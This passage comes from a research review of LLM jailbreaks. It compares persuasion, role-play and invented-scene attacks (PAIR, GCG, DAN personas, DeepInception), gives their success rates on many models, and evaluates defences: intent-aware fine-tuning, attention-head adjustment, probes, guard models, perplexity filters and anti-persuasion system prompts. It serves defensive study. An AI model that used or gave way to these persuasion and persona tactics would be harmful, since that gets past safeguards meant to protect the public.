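| Without appeals to legitimacy and norms | 77.5% | 62 |
| Without relationship factors | 71.2% | 57 |
| Without pressure | 71.2% | 57 |

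The situation seems to add little to the attack. Without it, the attack succeeded on five fewer goals, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the complete attack's success rate runs from 64.5% to 83.2%. In a separate test of defences, the complete attack succeeded 70.0% of the time against the undefended model, five points lower than in the first test even though nothing had been removed.

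Chen and colleagues also tried removing individual parts of the situation. The success rate was 76.3% without the time and place, 78.8% without the requester's identity and 72.5% without the guidance on how the model should see the exchange. None of these rates differed significantly from 75.0% in statistical tests. But the guidance still appeared in 70–85% of the situations that were supposed to lack it, because the writing model had reconstructed it from the rest.

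Making the request concrete mattered most. The factors in this group specify what the answer should contain, limit it to a manageable piece, and express confidence that the model can do it. In the sauce shop, this would mean asking for a shopping list for 20 jars instead of the secret recipe. Without these factors, the attack succeeded on 15 fewer goals. They also helped after a refusal. On the three more resistant models, Chen and colleagues found 43 cases in which the attack switched to concrete task framing after a low score. Only this group of factors was followed by a higher average score on all three models.

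However, the same group contains a factor called context plausibility, which makes the request fit a believable situation. Removing the group also removes some of the scene-setting, so the two components are less separate than they appear in the table. Chen and colleagues also caution that their results are associations and do not show what caused the model to comply.

A more basic difficulty for the question of transfer is that the situation in BLUEPRINT is a pretext about the real world. The caterer claims to be a real person, wants the real recipe, and treats the assistant as an assistant. Chen and colleagues instruct the writing model not to address the target as a character in the scene. Under the definitions used here, a false identity and a made-up deadline are persuasion. The ablation therefore shows how much a consistent backstory adds to persuasion, which is not much on GLM-4.7.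 It provides almost no evidence about invented scenes, such as a town where the law requires every shop to publish its recipes.

### Resistance within the persuasion family

An attack can also work without such a backstory. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade other models in conversations of up to five turns, using the 40 techniques from Zeng and colleagues. In each turn, the attacking model analyses the last reply, names a technique and writes the message. Its success rate averaged 87.3% on four small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Most successes came with the first message.

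Feng and colleagues also measured how often each technique worked on a model that had not yet given way. A logical appeal worked 53% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 47% on Qwen 2.5. Evidence worked 34% of the time on Qwen 2.5 but 10% on Llama 3.1. Appeals to shared values worked 2% of the time on Llama 3.1. Storytelling was the most effective technique on Gemma 2, at 47%, and on Qwen 2.5, at 63%.

"Resists persuasion" is therefore an imprecise description of a model. Llama 3.1 would look robust in a test that used appeals to shared values and weak in one that used logic. In the BLUEPRINT study, GLM-4.7 and the two OpenAI models also responded differently to the same technique. Promising a benefit in the opening message was associated with an eventual success rate that was 13.3 percentage points higher on GLM-4.7, but 15.1 points lower on GPT-5.1 and 41.3 points lower on GPT-OSS-120B.

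These percentages measure each model's weaknesses imperfectly, because the attacker chose which techniques to use and when. It never used 13 of the 40 techniques, and it tried those it left for later turns on harder goals, because it had already achieved the easy ones. Storytelling may also overlap with virtualisation. Two other models confirmed that 85.7% of a sample of messages used the technique they named, but this check did not cover whether the stories also created an imaginary world in which the answer was allowed.

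Feng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of four models and tested it on the other three. The attacker trained against Gemma 2 succeeded 84.6% of the time on the other models, while the one trained against Mistral succeeded only 57.2% of the time. They attribute the difference to the techniques each attacker had learned. Gemma 2 was vulnerable mainly to storytelling, which works on all four models. Mistral was easier to break and was also vulnerable to favours, negotiation and small commitments. These techniques accounted for 7.8% of successful attacks on it, compared with at most 2.5% on any other model, but such a small share can hardly explain the whole difference. Mistral may have been too easy to break to train a good attacker.

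### Models from 2026

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) has the most useful breakdown for current models. It covers Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1, and uses the same judging rule as Franco's study. All rates are per attempt.

| Model | One-shot persuasion |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% |

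Static templates, which include role-play framing, ciphers and other encodings, were less successful than persuasion on all three models. Franco's fixed disguises, for instance, almost never worked on Opus 4.8. The reverse was true of Claude 2, which resisted all persuasion but gave way to templates. Becoming very good at resisting known templates has not made Anthropic's newer models equally good at resisting persuasion.

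Role-play and invented scenes may still work on these models when they are not static templates, which are the easiest kind to recognise. The strongest attack in the study, a tree search in which a model keeps rewording the prompt, succeeded on between 5.02% and 8.75% of attempts, depending on the model attacked. Such a search can produce a persona or a scene whenever one helps, so some of its successes may have used role-play or invented scenes.

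*aiXamine* (2026) found a similar difference between fixed and changing prompts in models from several companies. It scores resistance out of 100, where higher is safer. In PAIR, the adaptive attack in these tests, a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure, and the rewrites often include personas and imaginary scenes.

| Model | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
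| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

These five models are almost indistinguishable on fixed prompts, but their scores on PAIR range from 20 to 99. So a good score on a list of old role-play prompts is weak evidence of resistance to a new prompt, even within the same family.

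Role-play also remains effective when results are averaged over many systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and templates formed one of the two most successful categories, along with wrappers and schemas, which put the request into a structured format. The category nearest to persuasion, content framing and deception, has no results because of a problem with the automated evaluator, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether systems that resisted persuasion also resisted role-play.

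Some developers seem to have achieved broader resistance than others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that succeed on more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This agrees with Luo and Han's finding that the same model often does best against several different attacks. But attacks can still achieve individual goals against a model without a universal jailbreak, as the tree search against Fable 5 shows. The leaderboard also does not report separate results for persuasion, role-play and invented scenes.

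Resistance can also fall sharply from one version of a model to the next. One-shot persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and its success rate on Fable 5.1 was within about one percentage point of the full tree search's. Even thorough testing of Fable 5 would not have shown how easily its successor could be persuaded.

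## What safety training teaches and which unseen attacks it covers

Developers can't train a model on jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so much of the value of safety training depends on whether it also protects against attacks missing from the training data. Attack success rates on commercial models are weak evidence of how well it does so. A model may resist an old persona because it learned something general or because that persona was in its training data, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Better evidence comes from examining the internals of open models and from experiments in which researchers choose the training data.

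### One weakness or several

The argument that all jailbreaks exploit a single weakness runs as follows:

1. A safety-trained model refuses a request when its internal processing registers the request as harmful.
2. Every jailbreak succeeds by making a harmful request seem acceptable.
3. Training against one jailbreak makes the model better at registering the harm beneath any disguise.
4. Resistance to one family should therefore carry over to the others.

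Zeng and colleagues suggest, but do not establish, that all jailbreaking is at root persuasion, which is a version of premise 2. On this view, asking the sauce shop's assistant to speak as Old Marta is an indirect way of convincing it that sharing the recipe is fine. Claude 2's results are hard to reconcile with this view, because the model resisted every persuasive prompt but gave way to hundreds of templates.

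The rival argument treats refusal as a process with several parts:

1. To refuse a disguised request, a model has to work out what the user wants, register that it is harmful, and give the harm more weight than the instruction to help.
2. Different families of attack interfere with different parts of this process.
3. Training against one family mainly repairs the part which that family exploits.
4. Resistance to one family may therefore leave a model open to the others.

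In the best-known account of this kind, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described two ways safety training fails. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) summarises both. In the first, competing objectives, the model has learned both to help and to be safe, and the attacker strengthens the pull towards helping, for example by claiming an educational purpose. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model learned its general abilities from far more text than its safety training used, so it can understand requests in forms that the safety training never covered.

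An appeal to a child's allergy fits competing objectives, and a request in a rare language fits mismatched generalisation. Role-play and virtualisation could fit either. An order to stay in character competes with the model's training to refuse, but a recipe painted on a wall in an imaginary town may also be unlike any of the safety training examples. The account therefore doesn't predict a sharp division between persuasion and these two families.

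Both arguments depend mostly on premise 3. Even if there is only one weakness, a model trained against persuasion might just learn to refuse whenever someone mentions allergies. If there are several weaknesses, training might still strengthen a part of the process that every attack has to get past.

### What a probe can show

As a model reads a prompt, it converts each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through a few dozen processing stages. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the prompt. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

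probability = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe on the shop's assistant might identify customers who are after the recipe just by detecting that their messages are longer. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) give the same warning in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* about their classifiers, which used the internal activity of several models to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Some of those models had never had safety training, so the classifiers may partly have picked up what jailbreaks look like, rather than anything to do with refusal.

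To find out whether activations cause an output, researchers have to change them and see whether the output changes. Kadali and Papalexakis tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, skipping the processing stages in which jailbreaks stood out most. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Those stages evidently matter for answering jailbreaks, but the result doesn't show whether different families of jailbreaks depend on them in the same way.

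### Whether different jailbreaks look alike inside the model

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find out in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five small open models. Their probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

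When the test included the same methods as the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each out of the training data in turn. On the omitted methods, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe. Guessing would give 50%. On the fifth model, Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training, average accuracy was 74–79%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on distinct internal mechanisms.

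The accuracy figures don't fully support that conclusion. Half the attempts in the probes' training data succeeded, but each omitted method seems to have kept its natural success rate. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful method worked only 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. A probe could rank a new method's prompts quite well and still score badly because it predicted too many successes. This might also explain the exception, since jailbreaks succeeded far more often on Ministral. Measuring how well the probes rank prompts would separate the two explanations.

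The test also omitted individual methods rather than whole families, so close relatives of the omitted method could remain in the training data. If the poor transfer is real, this makes it more striking. But the test did not examine whether persuasion and role-play have different mechanisms, and Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist which their probes could not capture.

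Another of their experiments fits the single-weakness argument better. They trained a probe on all the jailbreak methods together, then shifted the models' activations in the direction it associated with failed jailbreaks. Average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. Shifting the activations the opposite way raised it to 41.0%. The direction learned from jailbreaks therefore also affected compliance with undisguised requests.

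*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) provides the main evidence on the other side. It measures the difference between a model's activations on two versions of the same request, one plain and one wrapped in a jailbreak. This difference, called a jailbreak vector, describes how the wrapping changes the model's internal representation of the request. Vectors from different classes of jailbreak pointed in similar directions, even when the jailbreaks had little similarity in meaning, and a vector from one class could reduce the success of jailbreaks from other classes.

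Most of the effective jailbreaks also weakened the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. But the size of this drop did not match the success rates, so some attacks seem to work even when the model still represents the request as harmful. The cross-class effect may also have a simpler explanation, which is that subtracting a jailbreak vector just makes the model more likely to refuse. That would block many kinds of attack whether or not they share a weakness.

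The two sets of results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Subtracting activations shows the direction in which a disguise shifts a request, while Kirch and colleagues' probes had to predict whether the shift was large enough for the attack to succeed. Every disguise could shift requests in roughly the same direction, even if the activation patterns that predict success differ between disguises.

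Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, also trace jailbreaks to shared representations, but in their case the models do the sharing. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and drew ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. To measure the similarity of two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt inside each model, and calculated how far the two sets of neighbours overlapped:

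similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbour pairs found in either).

For very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, after which jailbreaks transferred better between the two. They argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training.

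This is good evidence about attackers who practise on an open model before attacking a closed one. It doesn't show whether the models share one weakness or several, because the same attacks would work on both just as reliably in either case.

### A harm signal that fades

A model could register that a request is harmful and still answer it. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using conversations that present a harmful act as the lesser evil in a moral dilemma. They compared the models' activations with a refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Activations on the dilemmas aligned clearly with this direction early in processing. The alignment faded in the middle stages, while for plain harmful requests it stayed strong.

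Chua and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm and then suppress it, but the early signal they found might instead be a reaction to alarming words, which harmless dilemmas contain too. In their data, harmful and harmless dilemmas became hard to tell apart in the middle stages, and they write in the heading for that finding that the models detect the framing but not the underlying harm.

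Either way, premise 1 of the single-weakness argument looks too simple, because a model can register harm internally without refusing. By the final stage, both models' internal states again pointed strongly towards refusal, but the models still produced harmful answers.

### Ways of training a model to refuse

Basic refusal training uses plain harmful requests and makes a chosen refusal more likely by minimising the sum of −log p over its words, where p is the probability the model gives each word. A known flaw is that the model may learn little more than to begin with a stock apology. In that case, an attacker who gets it to begin differently removes most of the protection.

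Adversarial training adds disguised requests to the data, each paired with a refusal. The shop would train its assistant on direct requests for the recipe and also on some requests for Old Marta.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a variant in which a teacher model receives the plain request and refuses, while the model in training receives the same request inside a jailbreak and learns to give the refusal that the plain version would get. The experiment used 100 harmful requests for training and 100 different ones for testing. Because the same automated attack, PAIR, generated the jailbreaks in both sets, the experiment tested the model on new requests but not on new families of attack.

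Safety training that uses only undisguised malicious prompts can give some protection against disguised ones. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models trained this way to reason about safety. The training substantially lowered the success of three unseen attacks: an optimised template, a request reworded in the past tense, and a prompt that supplies the first words of the answer. The models were less resistant to WildJailbreak, a collection with nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics. Training on a much larger set of safety examples gave about the same result on WildJailbreak, so the researchers recommended adding adversarial examples to the training.

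### Stating the intent first

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, train models to write down what the user wants before answering. Their method, Intent-FT, is meant to give the model practice at recognising the intent behind disguised requests, not just at refusing them.

They began with 100 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and the plain request behind each. A larger model received both versions and wrote a short passage deducing the plain request from the disguised one, followed by a safe reply. The model in training received only the disguised version and learned to write the deduction and then the reply. For Old Marta, the trained model might write that the character is a way to get the shop's secret recipe, and then decline.

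Yeo and colleagues mixed in five harmless instructions for every harmful one and gave these a statement of intent too. The statements never label a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could make the model refuse a harmless request. After training, the software ends every prompt with a marker that tells the model to begin by stating the intent.

Three models were tested on 100 harmful goals. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. All three models refused every plain request, so the table covers disguised requests and shows the percentage of goals for which an attack succeeded.

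| Model and training | PAIR | Invented story | Optimised template | Answer begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 88 | 49 | 90 | 41 |
| With plain refusals | 98 | 37 | 92 | 23 |
| With Intent-FT | 19 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 99 | 63 | 99 | 56 |
| With plain refusals | 100 | 5 | 94 | 61 |
| With Intent-FT | 22 | 6 | 49 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no extra training | 98 | 86 | 63 | not tested |
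| With plain refusals | 96 | 69 | 48 | not tested |
| With Intent-FT | 40 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

The invented story is DeepInception, a fixed template that places the request inside a story with several nested scenes. It is the clearest case of virtualisation here. Intent-FT almost eliminated the attack's successes. Extra training on plain refusals also nearly eliminated them on Qwen but had much less effect on the other two models, and it did not help against PAIR on any of the three.

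The table doesn't isolate the effect of stating the intent, because the Intent-FT training data also included disguised requests, which the plain-refusal data lacked. Yeo and colleagues also trained a version of Llama that had not yet been taught to be an assistant, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. It resisted PAIR much better and made fewer false refusals when the training included statements of intent than when it didn't. Prompting a model to state the intent, without this training, was less reliable. PAIR still achieved 32% of the goals on Llama, 60% on GPT-4.1-mini and 89% on Qwen.

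But training a model to state an intent is not enough without harmful examples. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the 500 harmless instructions, its answers to attacks remained very harmful. The answers became steadily less harmful as the number of disguised harmful examples rose, and 60 were enough for strong protection.

Intent-FT had moderate side effects. On three reasoning tests, it lowered Llama's scores by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points, changed GPT-4.1-mini's by about a point or less, and left Qwen's about the same or slightly higher. On 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often than before the training.

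Yeo and colleagues call the attacks unseen, which is true of the specific methods. But WildJailbreak covers so many tactics that even 100 examples from it probably include some personas and fictional settings. The success against DeepInception is therefore evidence that varied training protects against new attacks, but weaker evidence that training on one family of attacks protects against another.

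### Training on one kind of attack and testing on others

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, controlled the training data much more tightly. Their defence leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The method selects 20% of the heads and learns to turn the output of each up or down while the model reads the prompt. The multiplier is

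α = exp[λ · tanh(w · q/√d + b)],

where q describes what the head is looking for at that point in the text, d is the length of q, and w and b are learned. With λ = log 5, a head's output can shrink to a fifth or grow fivefold. The whole adjustment needs roughly 10,000 learned numbers, in models with billions of weights.

In the held-out test, Obidov and colleagues trained on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, all of a single kind. They measured how often five open models rejected nine kinds of attack. Six of these attacks, including GCG, add strings of characters found by an optimisation program. The table shows averages over the five models, and the fourth column also averages over the six string attacks.

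| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Handwritten jailbreaks | PAIR | Optimised strings | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 90.4% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 74.1% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 99.3% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 99.8% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| GCG strings only | 99.1% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Training on fifteen plain requests, none of them jailbreaks, raised the average rejection rate from 71.2% to 96.44%. This is the best evidence for the single-weakness argument, because the training data contained no disguise for the model to memorise. The models still answered 98.5% of ordinary instructions, and their rejection of harmless questions with alarming words rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything. By contrast, when Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all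 the weights on 30 examples of mixed kinds, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary instructions.

The kind of training data still mattered a little. Training on handwritten jailbreaks protected best against handwritten jailbreaks and PAIR, and training on GCG strings protected best against other strings. Without any disguised examples in training, the defence was weakest against the two kinds of attack that rewrite the request or surround it in ordinary language. Persuasion, role-play and invented scenes belong to these kinds, but Obidov and colleagues don't report them separately.

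The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions and short questions, with no role-play or fiction. A model trained on handwritten jailbreaks could therefore have learned to refuse any request involving a persona, even a harmless one, and the test would not have detected it.

These results seem to contradict Yeo and colleagues, who found plain refusals useless against PAIR, but the two papers count attempts differently, which explains at least part of the difference. Obidov and colleagues' 93.8% rejection rate is for fixed prompts tried once each, while Yeo and colleagues allowed PAIR up to 45 attempts per goal. If each attempt independently had a 6.2% chance of success, 45 attempts would achieve about 94% of the goals. When Obidov and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts against models trained on plain requests, the average rejection rate was 81.5%, so the attack succeeded about three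 times as often as the fixed prompts did. The average rejection rate across PAIR and an adaptive version of GCG was 85.23%.

### Combined techniques and the limits of reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to refuse harmful requests. The model writes answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Shida and colleagues argue that this only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so an unfamiliar prompt may still produce the harmful answer.

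On gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, combining techniques that have little effect on their own raised the success rate from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with three. The percentages are shares of seven harm categories, so success rose from one category to five. A combination of two techniques also succeeded in five. The test used 70 prompts and a single model.

Shida and colleagues interpret the result as support for mismatched generalisation, since the model had presumably learned to handle each technique but not the mixture. The single-weakness argument explains the result equally well. If every technique weakens the same signal, two together may weaken it enough to succeed where one alone fails. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

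### Shared recognition and separate disguises

The two arguments can be partly reconciled if a model needs only one concept of a harmful request for all families of attack, but has to learn separately to see through the disguises each family uses.

This fits the AttentionSwitch results quite well. Training on plain requests worked best against optimised strings, which leave the original request visible. It worked slightly less well against handwritten jailbreaks and PAIR, which can hide or reword the request. Chua and colleagues also found signs of a shared notion of harm. They trained harm detectors on moral dilemmas and tested them on four unseen attacks, including Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts. Detectors that read the later processing stages scored 0.62–0.77, which is far from perfect, while those that read the early stages scored only 0.09–0.20.

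Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had already jailbroken the original models and added a statement of the user's intent, written by a model trained with Intent-FT. They left the disguise in place. The added statement stopped almost all the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and many of those on Llama, so those models had mostly failed to recognise the intent behind the prompts.

On Qwen it helped much less, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to Qwen's weaker original safety training. If so, a model can be told what a user wants and still comply, so the reconciliation must add that the model has to act on the harm once it recognises it. The fading signal in Chua and colleagues' dilemmas also suggests this, as do the jailbreaks in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that worked without much reducing the model's sense of harm.

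Practice at recognising disguised requests may not help an assistant much against persuasion. A customer who argues that withholding the recipe endangers children hides nothing, because the argument is about why the assistant should give the recipe away. Likewise, an assistant that has learned to resist such arguments may still fail to notice that a description of a painted wall contains the recipe.

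### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would be to train a model against persuasion alone and then attack it with role-play. A search found no such experiment, although one may exist.

The closest defence is ERR, which Chua and colleagues trained on moral dilemmas. A detector estimates how harmful a prompt's purpose is, from 0 to 1, and scales the effect of a small set of extra weights accordingly. When it detects no harm, the model can run exactly as before. The trained model discusses the ethics of a harmful dilemma without giving usable help, rather than refusing outright.

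| Model | Moral dilemmas | Persuasive prompts | Disguised and reassembled requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 23% |
| With ERR | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 41% | 50% |
| With ERR | 1% | 0% | 6% |

The dilemmas are a kind of persuasion because they give the model a moral reason to comply, though their imaginary situations also make them similar to invented scenes. Resistance clearly carried over to other persuasive prompts and to an attack outside the three families, which hides a request by splitting it into pieces. Chua and colleagues did not test the defence on role-play. On Llama, the defence caused many false refusals. The rate on one set of harmless prompts rose from 3% to 27%, although training on whole conversations brought it back to 3%.

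*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes a related experiment that trained models on 9,497 cases where a model had been persuaded to abandon a correct answer. The training was meant to make models keep to facts, however, and a model that learns to defend a correct answer about medicine may not maintain a refusal.

Researchers could run the missing experiment cheaply on a small open model, but they would need a control model trained on the same number of plain requests. AttentionSwitch suggests that training on a few plain requests can protect against many disguises, so a persuasion-trained model might resist role-play only because it had seen more refusals. Suppose role-play attacks succeed 40% of the time before persuasion training and 15% afterwards. The persuasion examples contributed nothing to the transfer if the control also ends at 15%, and most of it if the control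 ends at 35%. The test should also include harmless role-play, since a model that refuses to play any character would score perfectly on the attacks.

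## Screening and rewriting the request

A developer who doesn't know which attacks the safety training covers can act on each request before it reaches the model. The developer can block suspicious requests, add instructions that warn the model about them, or rewrite them.

Suppose a customer of the sauce shop writes the grandma appeal as a long letter that ends by asking how the grandmother made her sauce. If the shop blocks such messages, the letter never reaches the assistant. If it adds an instruction warning about emotional appeals and borrowed identities, the assistant reads that instruction along with the whole letter. If it rewrites the message, the assistant receives only "How do you make the sauce?", which it has learned to refuse.

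These defences fail for different reasons. A filter fails if it doesn't detect what the customer wants. A warning fails if it doesn't work on the same model that the customer is trying to persuade. A rewrite fails if it keeps the story or loses the question, or if the assistant doesn't then refuse the question.

### Filters for improbable text

Some filters look only at how predictable a message is. They calculate its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

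perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σ log p(fragment, given the text before it)],

where n is the number of fragments. If every fragment has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Less predictable text scores higher.

This works against the gibberish that optimisation programs add to requests. Suppose a message has 100 fragments and a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds 20 fragments that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The message's perplexity rises to about 56, so a filter with a limit of 50 would block it. But the letter about the grandmother might score 20, like any other letter, and a limit low enough to stop it would also stop most of the shop's ordinary messages. Fiction gets through for the same reason, because a customer can describe a strange idea, such as a town that paints its recipes on walls, in ordinary sentences.

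Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests because their persuasive prompts are coherent and predictable. They don't report measurements, but the claim is plausible because a language model wrote the prompts by choosing the most probable next fragment at each step, which tends to produce predictable text.

Some filters make random changes to a prompt and check how the answer changes. They work better against gibberish than against persuasion, because a few typing errors can ruin an optimised string but leave an argument intact. Four such filters reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks on GPT-4 from 92% to between 80% and 86%. Three of the four had no effect on Llama 2.

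### Guard models and keyword filters

A guard model classifies a message by its meaning, so fluent writing alone doesn't get an attack past it. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several guards with other defences, with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B as the target. The role-play test used 390 prompts based on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known persona that supposedly has no restrictions. The last column of the table averages results on two sets of harmless prompts, one of everyday instructions and one of prompts that look suspicious.

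| Defence | Role-play attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.8% | 5.3% |
| Second model that looks for harmful intent | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| Safety reminder (better of two versions) | 38.2% | 1.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 42.1% | 0.5% |
| Instruction to put safety before helpfulness | 32.6% | 5.4% |
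| DoubtProbe | 24.9% | 1.9% |

None of the guards did well at both stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 stopped most of the role-play attacks but also blocked four in five harmless requests, while Llama Guard 4 let through most of the attacks that worked without a defence. But the figures for the two older guards are hard to believe. Llama Guard 2 blocked 71.3% of the everyday instructions but only 46.8% of the prompts meant to look suspicious. A guard that was merely too cautious should block a larger share of the suspicious-looking prompts, so the test set-up may be partly responsible.

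SmoothLLM, one of the methods that randomly alter the prompt, gives results that depend on its settings. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it stopped nearly every attack but also refused 96.4% of harmless requests. When Hong and colleagues ran it on six commercially hosted models, the average attack success rate fell only from 26.5% to 22.8%, and accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by just 2.8 percentage points.

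Hong and colleagues also tested a crude keyword filter that deletes words such as "kill" from the request. It reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 9.9%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 69 points. Refusals of those questions rose by only 15 points, so most of the lost accuracy would not have shown up in a count of false refusals.

### Telling the model not to give way

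Adding an instruction takes much less computing than running a guard model. Zeng and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model that it is helpful, "not easily persuaded" and knows right from wrong. The success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 92% to 38% on GPT-4, from 94% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 92% to 30% on Llama 2. The models' ordinary answers got only slightly worse, with the score on MT-bench, which rates answers to open-ended questions out of 10, falling from 8.97 to 8.85.

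The same instruction also helped against attacks that are not obviously persuasive. On GPT-3.5, the success rate of GCG's optimised strings fell from 86% to zero, and on GPT-4, PAIR's fell from 54% to 14%. Partly because of these results, Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be persuasion. But the instruction also reminds the model of right and wrong, and they did not test that reminder without the words about persuasion, so a general reminder might have worked just as well.

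In 2025, Zhang and colleagues adapted the instruction to personas, telling the model that it will not easily adopt a bad one. They tested this instruction and two other defences against the personas they had evolved to prevent refusals. Of the other two, one used GPT-4o to reword the persona and one told the model to put safety first. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, so higher figures are better. AdvBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, and TrustLLM is a set of jailbreak prompts.

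| Condition | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 99.2% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| Persona, no defence | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Warning against bad personas | 48.5% | 18.8% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Persona reworded | 26.7% | 23.3% | 30.2% | 22.4% |
| Safety-first instruction | 16.2% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 26.6% |

On AdvBench, the warning restored about half of GPT-4o's refusals but very few of GPT-4o-mini's. On the TrustLLM prompts, it was less effective than rewording, even for GPT-4o. A developer who tested the warning on only one model and one set of requests could easily misjudge its value.

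These figures can't be compared directly with those for the anti-persuasion instruction, because Zeng and colleagues counted harmful answers while Zhang and colleagues counted refusals. The difference matters because the persona alone rarely produced harmful answers to the AdvBench requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test the warning against the far more dangerous combination of the persona and persuasion.

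Zhang and colleagues also put the persona in the system prompt, where it has the most influence and where a customer couldn't put it, so the warning might work better in practice. But they did not evolve new personas against the warning, as an adaptive attacker would.

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, safety reminders and examples of refusals also had little effect on role-play.

Instructions can even make a model less safe. Hong and colleagues tested RPO, which adds protective text found by an optimisation program, on five small open models. Under their main judge, the average attack success rate rose from 37.9% to 41.2%, and the defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 17.7% of matched cases. Under a second judge, the success rate did not clearly change, so the harm is uncertain, but the tests showed little sign of a benefit.

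### A summariser in front of the model

An instruction leaves the attack in place. Zeng and colleagues' strongest defence removes it by sending the request through a second model that reduces it to its main question. They built this summariser in 2024 as follows:

1. They took 50 persuasive prompts and paired each with the plain harmful request behind it.
2. They added 50 harmless instructions, each paired with a short summary from GPT-4. Without these, the summariser could have learned to turn every message into a harmful request.
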